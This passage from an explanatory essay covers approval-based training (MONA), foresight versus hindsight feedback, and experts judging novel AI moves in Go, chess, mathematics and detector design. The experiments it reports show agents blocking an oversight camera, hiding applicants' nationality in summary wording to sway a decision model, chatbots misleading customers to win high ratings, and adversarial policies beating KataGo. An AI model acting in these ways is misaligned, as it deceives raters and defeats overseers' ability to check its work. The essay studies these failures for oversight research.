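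Even when the foresight had large errors, the researchers found some horizon at which agents did well without hacking, and they conclude that inaccurate foresight can be good enough. But they could choose that horizon because they had a second score that correctly measured what the agents did. A developer who cannot recognise the hack has no such score. If she sees her agent failing, she may lengthen the horizon until the measured reward improves, without knowing whether the improvement came from good work or from a blocked camera.

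In a variant of the environment, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The researchers point out that in practice developers will not know how complex a hack is, so they will have to choose the horizon cautiously.

The researchers also removed the approval and found that having no overseer was safer than having a sufficiently bad one. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but they hacked less than agents trained with very noisy approval, which had a typical error of 0.9, almost the value of a box.

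The researchers think this fits their view that short-sighted training provides safety and approval provides competence. That explains why agents without approval struggled with the task, but not why noisy approval increased hacking. Perhaps an agent that looks several steps ahead can head for positions that noisy approval happens to overrate, much as a wide search is more likely to find an overseer's mistakes.

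Random noise is also a poor imitation of the errors people make about novel actions. It raises some values and lowers others, and it is no larger for strange positions than for ordinary ones, so it leaves out errors with a shared cause, like those of the manager who doesn't know how banks detect fraud. The simulated overseer also started with the correct value of every position, including those where the agent had blocked the camera. The experiment is therefore reassuring about overseers who know roughly what is good but rate it carelessly, and much less so about overseers whose ratings are skewed by one mistaken belief.

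### An overseer that learns from examples

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculated foresight with an overseer that learned from examples. One simple statistical model estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

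| | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data that the MONA team released, so they confirm the original results but are not a fresh replication. Only the last column comes from new training, in which the agent never hacked but mostly left the task undone. Its average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for using all 50 moves without delivering a box.

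Heath ran this pilot alone on a small budget. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have started blocking the camera.

The learned overseer also had an advantage that real ones may lack. To estimate the probability of hacking, it needed examples that someone had already labelled as hacking, but MONA is supposed to protect against hacks the overseer doesn't recognise. Because the overseer learned from how earlier attempts ended, it resembles someone who approves an action because similar ones went well. It would have little basis for judging an action that was not in the examples.

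### When a fixed model plays out the rest

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes in the loan task, while keeping training short-sighted. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the language model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Nobody was training the fixed model, so it could not learn a code together with the agent. But it was already more likely to reject an applicant whose finances sounded worrying, so the agent only had to learn which wording influenced it. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, they found that this affected the decisions, except with approval from the automated rater.

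The fixed model accurately forecast a flawed reward. The rater checked only for references to nationality, so it had almost no foresight, yet it was the safer overseer. The experiment bears out Ngo's warning about perfect forecasts of a flawed reward. It is also a case where an overseer foresaw the payoff but not how it would come about.

The researchers also used a fixed model as the decision-maker to study how the hack develops under ordinary RL. Early in training, the fixed model scored nearly as well from the agent's summaries as the agent did, so the agent was using wording that would sway an ordinary reader. By the end, the agent scored much better than the fixed model because it had learned to pick up hints in its own summaries that the fixed model missed. The hack had come to depend on coordination between the agent's two steps, though it needed little at first.

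### Showing raters what happened

Liang and colleagues recommend simulated hindsight, which is almost the opposite of MONA. They argue that an adviser's words influence what raters predict, so training on foresight feedback teaches the adviser to create unrealistic expectations.

The team tested this with chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants or courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The team trained two of Meta's smaller language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations, including 10,000 pairs for training. With foresight feedback, the simulated customer chose the better service based on the conversations. With hindsight feedback,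 it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if two televisions have the required resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

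In the main experiment, with Llama-2-7B, foresight feedback produced a chatbot with a satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1. But its customers' average score was −0.71, so most of them had bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the satisfaction rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average score was higher, at 0.18. The simulator did not have to be very good. The average score was still 0.12 when the team simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own underlying model.

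The team then recruited 200 people online to try chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained on foresight feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight feedback. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate is how often they returned it.

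| | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their ratings at that point did not show which one had misled them. These people only tested the finished chatbots, which were trained on feedback from the larger model. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's preference every time. Feedback from people would therefore plausibly have had a similar effect, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

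The experiment is strong evidence that an adviser can learn to exploit raters who depend on it for information, but weaker evidence that people are bad at forecasting. If the customers had seen the list of features, they could have caught a false claim about a television without predicting anything. An overseer of a novel action may lack facts that the agent has and also not know what follows from the facts she does have. Liang and colleagues did not separate these two problems.

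### What hindsight leaves out

Hindsight feedback can also miss bad recommendations. In one of the team's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended one for $950 as the only suitable model, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. A customer who buys the $950 model will find that its racks adjust as promised and will have no reason to complain, because she doesn't see how the alternative would have turned out.

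Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater learns everything about all the options. This is possible in a simulated shop with three products, but someone who has just approved a novel action usually cannot see what the alternatives would have led to.

The rater also has to see far enough ahead. The team gives a limit on the error that comes from stopping early. If each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the rater sees N steps of consequences, then the measured difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

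γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, about 1.1 for one who sees 20, and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The limit covers only consequences after the replay stops, and it assumes that what the rater sees is accurate.

Replays therefore suit purchases, where the customer soon finds out whether the television has the right resolution, but they are less suited to the payments case. If banks took six months to react to instant retries, a one-month replay would show the extra revenue but not the harm.

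### Where the two results conflict

In reply, Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan experiment with the fixed model as an example of how hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacking. They regard misleading a customer as a single-step hack, a type that MONA does not address.

The measurements are compatible because each team chose a setting in which the other team's preferred feedback was unreliable. In the shop experiment, a chatbot advised a customer on one purchase, so it had little opportunity to set up a hack for later, and the simulated outcome depended on what the product was really like. In the loan experiment, the researchers deliberately rewarded biased decisions, so a rater who saw the outcomes would have seen a misleading score.

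The two papers disagree about simulators. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated world give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the simulator computes the consequences of a purchase without access to the conversation. But the simulated customer reads the conversation and decides what to buy. The fixed model in the loan experiment played a similar role, and the agent learned to manipulate it. Steering a simulated customer is harmless if the final score captures everything that matters. In the dishwasher example the score did not, and the customer overpaid by $180.

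They also support conflicting approaches when the overseer cannot foresee the result and nobody can measure it fully. Suppose the payments agent claims that the banks don't object to instant retries. With foresight feedback, the manager may believe this and approve, in which case training will reinforce reassuring claims. With hindsight feedback, she sees that collections rose, but not that two banks have started treating the company as a fraud risk. Training will then reinforce whatever raises collections, including ways of keeping the banks' complaints from reaching her.

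Neither team trained agents in an environment where both failures could happen. Such an experiment would need an agent with information its raters lack, a flawed measure of success, and enough steps for the agent to exploit that measure. Researchers could then train the same agent with each kind of feedback and compare the damage.

### No chance to find something better

These tasks were short. The loan and programming agents made two decisions each, and the camera task lasted at most 50 moves. The language models the teams trained date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current agents. Stronger agents might find hacks that look better to a rater at every step.

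The tasks also did not include cases where the best action is one the overseer cannot easily recognise as good, which is where advance approval should reduce performance most. In each of MONA's environments, the overseer could easily recognise the best behaviour as good: writing varied tests, ignoring nationality, or pushing one box into the hole. The only surprising strategies that increased reward were harmful. An agent restricted to what its overseer understood therefore lost nothing of value, and Lindner told Filan that MONA agents did better by the true measure in these experiments. Approval that penalised every unfamiliar action, including good ones, could have looked just as successful.

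To measure how much performance is lost when an overseer underrates good strategies, researchers need a task in which an agent can find such strategies. They also need a reliable measure of success, so that they can tell these strategies from hacks. Board games meet both conditions, and Filan suggested to Lindner that someone train a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur.

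## Unfamiliar moves in Go and chess

During professional Go and chess matches, commentators judge each move as it is played. Afterwards, anyone can use a stronger program to check how good each move was. Games therefore provide a record of experts' first judgments and a fairly reliable answer to compare them with, both of which are hard to get for most novel actions.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A group of stones comes off the board if the opponent completely surrounds it.

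### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It won the second game on 10 March, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Its move 37 in that game is now the standard example of a machine doing something no expert would have thought of.

*The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes *Wired*'s description of the position. AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone just beneath a single white stone of Lee's, in a mostly empty area on the right. Go players call this move a shoulder hit, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoided a fifth-line shoulder hit so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side while the player gets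 only vaguer influence over the centre.

AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to choose a given move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that its estimate for Move 37 was 1 in 10,000.

The commentators did not know what to make of the move at first. *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*, a post on kottke.org, reports that Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, called it "a creative move". Fan Hui, the European champion, found it odd and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it, according to The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016). But Fan was more familiar with AlphaGo's style than anyone else in the building, having played against it for five months, during which his world ranking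 rose from 633rd to the 300s.

Accounts of Lee's reaction differ. In the report that kottke.org quotes, he left the table in surprise after the move. Filan, who has watched the video, says that Lee was already away when AlphaGo played it, and that he came back and thought hard. Neither account describes him treating the move as a mistake he could exploit. Lee later said, in a statement that Google DeepMind publishes, that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative and did more than calculate probabilities.

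AlphaGo's win is weak evidence about any single move, since a typical game has about 200 moves. Analysis by later programs is better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports the analysis of KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than any human. KataGo would have played one other move first and then, after the reply, the same move as AlphaGo.

### Would an overseer have approved it?

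Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 looked like a blunder at first and that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was. They cite it as an example of the excellent strategies that an agent trained with MONA would miss. They add that the move turned out well because the reward in Go, which is for winning the game, is perfectly specified.

Filan thinks Move 37 is a poor example. Top players would not have come up with it, but they seemed to see its purpose once it was played, and Lee certainly did not think it had made the game easier for him. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of how often a human would play the move. An overseer only has to judge the move, and nobody has estimated how often a human would have approved it.

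Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue is a similar case from chess. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, describe how the computer's subtle play in the second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. He could see that the play was good, but he could not believe that a machine had produced it.

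However, seeing that a move is reasonable may not be enough. Filan concedes that the experts who watched Move 37 did not understand why it should be the best move, and stayed somewhat sceptical. If Redmond had only had to allow or block the move, he might well have allowed it, because he would only have needed to find it acceptable. Under MONA, he would have had to rate it above every familiar alternative, because training would otherwise have favoured one of those. Farquhar and colleagues can therefore be right that their method would hardly have learned the move, even if Filan is right that experts took it seriously.

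The choice of overseer also matters. Lindner told Filan that a human expert would probably not have valued the move highly. Filan agreed about strong amateurs but thought a top professional might have valued it highly, even in 2016. Lindner suggested that in training, a team of experts could debate such a move at length before rating it, which commentators on live television could not do.

Move 37 is famous because it worked. Filan points out that modern programs don't rate all of AlphaGo's odd moves as good, and some were mistakes. An overseer who learned from Move 37 to approve whatever AlphaGo proposed would have approved those mistakes too. Famous anecdotes can't show how often experts' first opinions are right. A fair test of their foresight would count this across every move that surprised them, good and bad.

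A human can also surprise an AI. Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. An unlikely move is therefore not a sign of superhuman insight, and a much stronger player can fail to prepare for one.

### Ten moves later, or two hundred

Filan prefers examples from the opening, where programs overturned a good deal of accepted theory. An expert judges a strange early move to be bad because she thinks she has a reply that punishes it. She plays it, and the program answers with a move she had not considered. After this happens two or three times, she realises that her reply was weaker than she thought and the strange move was better. Filan estimates that about ten moves of play are often enough to correct such a misjudgment.

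Experts had learned the same theory and so tended to make these mistakes together, which means that asking several of them would not have helped much. In 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo. Gobet and Sala report that he said afterward that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" after thousands of years of improving their tactics.

Playing ten moves ahead takes little effort in Go, because anyone can set up a second board and put the stones back afterwards. An overseer approving a real-world action can do the same only if she has a simulator or can run a small trial. Using either would also make her rating depend more on outcomes.

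In chess endgames, even looking many moves ahead can fail to explain a move. An endgame tablebase is a database of every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it by working backwards from every checkmate, marking each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw and recording how many moves a win takes. These results are exact, so any disagreement with them is the player's mistake.

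Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built an early table for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which chess books treated as a fairly routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table's defence within 50 moves, and failed. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move. Experts were more wrong about two bishops against a knight. For more than a century they had believed that the knight could usually draw from a certain defensive position. In 1983, one of Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win, though it can take 66 moves.

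Later tables contain wins that take more than 200 moves, and even grandmasters cannot explain the purpose of most of those moves. A player who looked ten moves ahead in one of these wins would see no apparent progress. Using only her own understanding, she could not tell the winning move from a dozen that give up the win.

She could still approve the right move by reading the label "win" in the table. She would then foresee the result but not how the move leads to it. This is safe in chess because the rules are fixed and nothing outside the board matters, so no way of winning can do harm. A payments manager cannot rely on a label like this, because customers can be harmed in ways the forecast leaves out.

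### Filan's proposed experiment

Filan suggested to Lindner a Go experiment that could show how much MONA reduces performance, which arguments over single moves can't. The overseer of a program like AlphaGo would be a 5-dan amateur, who is good but well below the best amateurs, let alone professionals. The amateur's estimate of who is winning would serve as the approval, and the experiment would measure how far the trained program surpasses the amateur.

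Go has no reward until somebody wins, so at almost every turn the program would learn to play the move that the amateur rates highest. This could make the program stronger than he is, because he may recognize a better move than the one he would have played, just as the negotiator could recognize a better opening than her own. The program can improve on his choice in this way dozens of times in a game.

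But the amateur's understanding stays the same throughout. In ordinary training, a program like KataGo learns from games against itself to predict who will win, so its estimates improve along with its play. The program in Filan's experiment would lack that feedback, so the amateur's misjudgments of positions would limit it. With so many legal moves to choose from, it would often find one he overrates.

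A program trained on an amateur's judgment might end up slightly stronger than the amateur, far stronger than every human, or anywhere in that wide range. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, reached 5,185. At that difference, the best human would expect to win about one game in 1,600.

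Lindner expects something closer to the second result. He thinks the program would miss some exceptionally good moves but might still become significantly superhuman, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them. He called the experiment a great proposal and said that training such systems is no longer very hard. It was only an idea when they spoke, and Filan hoped that a graduate student would take it up, perhaps with computing power from volunteers.

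Filan suggested replacing the human with an online program of the same strength, and perhaps letting it look a few moves ahead. That would make the experiment affordable, but a program may misjudge different positions than a person would. Go would also be a favourable test for MONA, because the amateur can see the whole board and the agent cannot mislead him with words.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

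An overseer's understanding can change. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn ideas that AlphaZero had developed by itself. The researchers cite Move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

They searched for such ideas in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for each position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it considered worse. Call the network's numbers at step t of the preferred line z⁺ₜ, and those of the worse line z⁻ₜ. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that solves

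minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the other at each step when the numbers are weighted by v. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, keeps most of them at zero. The resulting vector, which the researchers call a concept, is a candidate for what AlphaZero was optimising.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the right move in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games too well to count as new.

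All four players were current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
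|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn one square, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count loses 9 points of material for 6. White comes out better only because the pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost. An overseer comparing the two bishop moves would have had to foresee the queen sacrifice to know that the difference mattered.

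The players' scores rose from 25% to 47% after they studied only 12 to 16 solved puzzles each. This is an encouraging sign that top experts can extend their judgment quickly, although they still missed more than half of the later puzzles. The sample was tiny, and there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the first round may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general.

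The players also had to find the move, and judging a move that someone else proposes should be easier. Experiments in which chess players choose among moves recommended by advisers more closely resemble an overseer's task.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Much larger numbers are available for Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and compared its chance of winning with that of the human's move:

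decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the score is 97.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. The researchers defined the novel move in each game as the first to produce a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. The table gives the researchers' estimates of average quality, in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before the programs arrived.

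| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, professionals tended to choose worse moves when they tried something new than when they played something familiar. Afterwards, the gap fell from 0.61 points to 0.09. This is some of the best evidence that experts' judgment is worse for novel actions and that they can largely close the gap. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers measured the moves people played and not their predictions. The definition of novelty is also broad. More than half of the novel moves come before move 10, and some must have looked quite ordinary to the players.

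Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to fully explain the professionals' improvement. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just played a move KataGo would not have chosen.

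The researchers leave open whether the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed elite play, describes a natural experiment that supports a causal link. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites a study that found little change in the quality of play until a free program came out in early 2017, almost a year after Lee's defeat. Apparently, watching AlphaGo win was not enough, and players needed a program they could use to check thousands of their own moves.

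Players could also be wrong repeatedly, because a bad move in a practice game harms nobody. An overseer cannot practise this way with irreversible actions.

Without such feedback, professional players may have misjudged good new openings for years. The quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues speculate that professionals discovered better openings, did not appreciate how good they were, and gave them up. The researchers say the pattern needs further investigation.

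### When the superhuman program was wrong

All of these studies rely on strong programs to evaluate moves. This works well for ordinary positions, but even KataGo's evaluations can be badly wrong for kinds of positions that were rare in its training.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

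The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounding it. A human would notice the danger and save the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the stones, so an overseer relying on it would have had no useful warning.

Letting KataGo calculate for longer helped, but not enough. When it examined ten million possible continuations per move, instead of the usual 4,096 in these tests, it still lost 36 of 50 games. Examining that many takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. An overseer who misunderstands a type of situation may likewise gain little from more time to think about it.

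Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo constantly since its public release in 2019, but no one was known to have exploited this weakness. Its good record came from games between players who were trying to play well, and the adversary searched for positions outside that record. Christiano's approval-directed agent Arthur would pose the same problem for its overseer, Hugh, if it searched widely for actions that Hugh overrates.

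People could exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The same trick worked on several other superhuman programs, which suggests that consulting more programs of this type would not have been a good safeguard. Consulting a competent human might have helped, because people make different mistakes.

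KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against one updated version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the updated version when that version examined 4,096 continuations per move. The retrained adversary built the ring in a slightly different way.

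## Unfamiliar designs in science and engineering

A Go player can check a strange move with a program stronger than any human. Scientists and engineers who get a strange proposal from a machine usually have no such program, so they test the proposal itself. Some of these tests are far more conclusive than others. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but a simulation covers only the physics programmed into it. A bench test involves real physics, but only under the conditions of one laboratory, and results in sick mice are a rough guide to results in patients.

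In most of the famous cases, experts came to rely on a machine's proposal because it passed this kind of test. They did not have to predict that it would pass, so these successes are weak evidence about how well overseers can predict the consequences of an action.

### A hypothesis most experts believed

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of later papers assumed this to argue that other problems are hard too.

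In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Paturi was surprised, but Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. If an AI had asked both men beforehand to rate whether trying to refute it was a good use of time, they would probably have given very different ratings.

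The model found an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, has an exponent that grows in proportion to

n × log log n / √(log n).

The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n, so faster software is unlikely soon.

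OpenAI's model found its proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false on 16 October and checked it the next day in Lean, a program that reads a proof as code and rejects any step that does not follow. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to examine the work but wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described their verdict as pending. By then Anthropic had released its own proof, and the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler ones. In the post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, the writer considers it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false, despite not having verified the proof. That seems reasonable, since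 an error is less likely to survive both a formal check and several people rewriting the argument.

Experts sometimes predict such results correctly. In November 2026, an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that his prediction was right and that the result rules out a class of quantum speedups most of his colleagues had not believed in. One correct prediction and one wrong one are too few to give a success rate, but they show that a surprising proof can come from a field where experts' guesses are often sensible.

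### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a person still has to confirm that this statement accurately expresses the problem to be solved. That takes expertise, but much less foresight than judging a half-finished argument.

In another OpenAI result, a model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists accepted the result on 10 November 2026 after checking that the formal version matched the problem. They relied on Lean to check the argument itself, and said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

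Even the proposer may not understand the argument. Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude, and he warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The mathematician James Maynard nevertheless put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%. Reports conflict on how far outsiders had checked it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof, but according to the newspaper's other article, nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement was the right one.

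A formal check can also cover a different argument from the one people read. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean version. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found a lemma for which the written proof gives a stronger estimate than the Lean code establishes. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So a reader who trusted Lean to verify the hard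 steps in the written proof would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

Still, mathematics is among the most forgiving settings for approval. A wrong proof does no harm until somebody relies on it, so an overseer could let a machine attempt any proof and review only those that pass checking.

### Detectors that exist only in a simulator

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) splits laser light between two four-kilometre arms and compares the beams that come back. The comparison reveals the tiny changes in arm length that a passing gravitational wave causes. People designed this layout and its planned successors.

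In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for alternative detector designs. They built a grid of simulated mirrors, lasers and beam splitters with hundreds of adjustable settings that determined the layout. A simulator calculated how sensitive each layout was to gravitational waves at 100 frequencies, and a search program adjusted the settings to improve that sensitivity. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

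The researchers compared the designs with Voyager, a proposed next-generation LIGO detector. They first tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so that a design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity for the best design in each frequency range.

| Target | Compared with tuned Voyager | Compared with original Voyager |
|---|---|---|
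| General use | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Very early black holes | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

Tuning the settings produced much of the improvement seen with the new layout for early black holes. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would give the layout too much credit.

Many of the layouts looked odd. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through a beam splitter at the corner. In most of the designs that Krenn and his colleagues examined, separate lasers feed the arms from the side. The supernova design also sends light around a ring that contains two 10-gram mirrors, and the pressure of the light on these mirrors amplifies the signal about a thousandfold. The researchers worked out how several designs functioned only after the search had found them. They compared the designs with Voyager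 but didn't compare them with experts' forecasts, so their results don't show how many of these layouts a physicist would have turned down.

Some of the proposals were bad, which the researchers discovered by testing them further. When the simulator evaluated sensitivity at fewer frequencies, the search produced detectors with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. These detectors got excellent scores but would have been useless in practice, an example of reward hacking by a program that optimizes only its score. The researchers fixed the problem by evaluating sensitivity at more frequencies.

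The researchers found a more serious failure later, when they simplified three of their best designs by hand and then calculated the thermal noise, which comes from the tiny random motion of warm mirror coatings. The search had ignored this noise for these designs, and it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities between small mirrors. The researchers raised the minimum distance between components from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. An overseer who had approved the first versions based on their simulated sensitivity would have approved detectors that did not work.

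Other problems of this kind may exist, and Krenn and colleagues list controllability, lost light and tolerance to imperfections among the things that still need detailed study. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that humans are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". These detectors have been shown to work only in simulation. A follow-up paper, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), also uses simulated detectors and trains neural networks to stand in for the slow simulator. That makes each test faster but adds a second way for the test to differ from reality.

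Krenn and his colleagues think the approach can succeed in any field with a huge number of possible designs, a well-defined objective, and a reliable and reasonably fast simulator. In such a field, an overseer needs little foresight to choose among simulated designs but a good deal to approve building one, because she then has to predict whatever the simulator leaves out.

### A circuit that did not work as drawn

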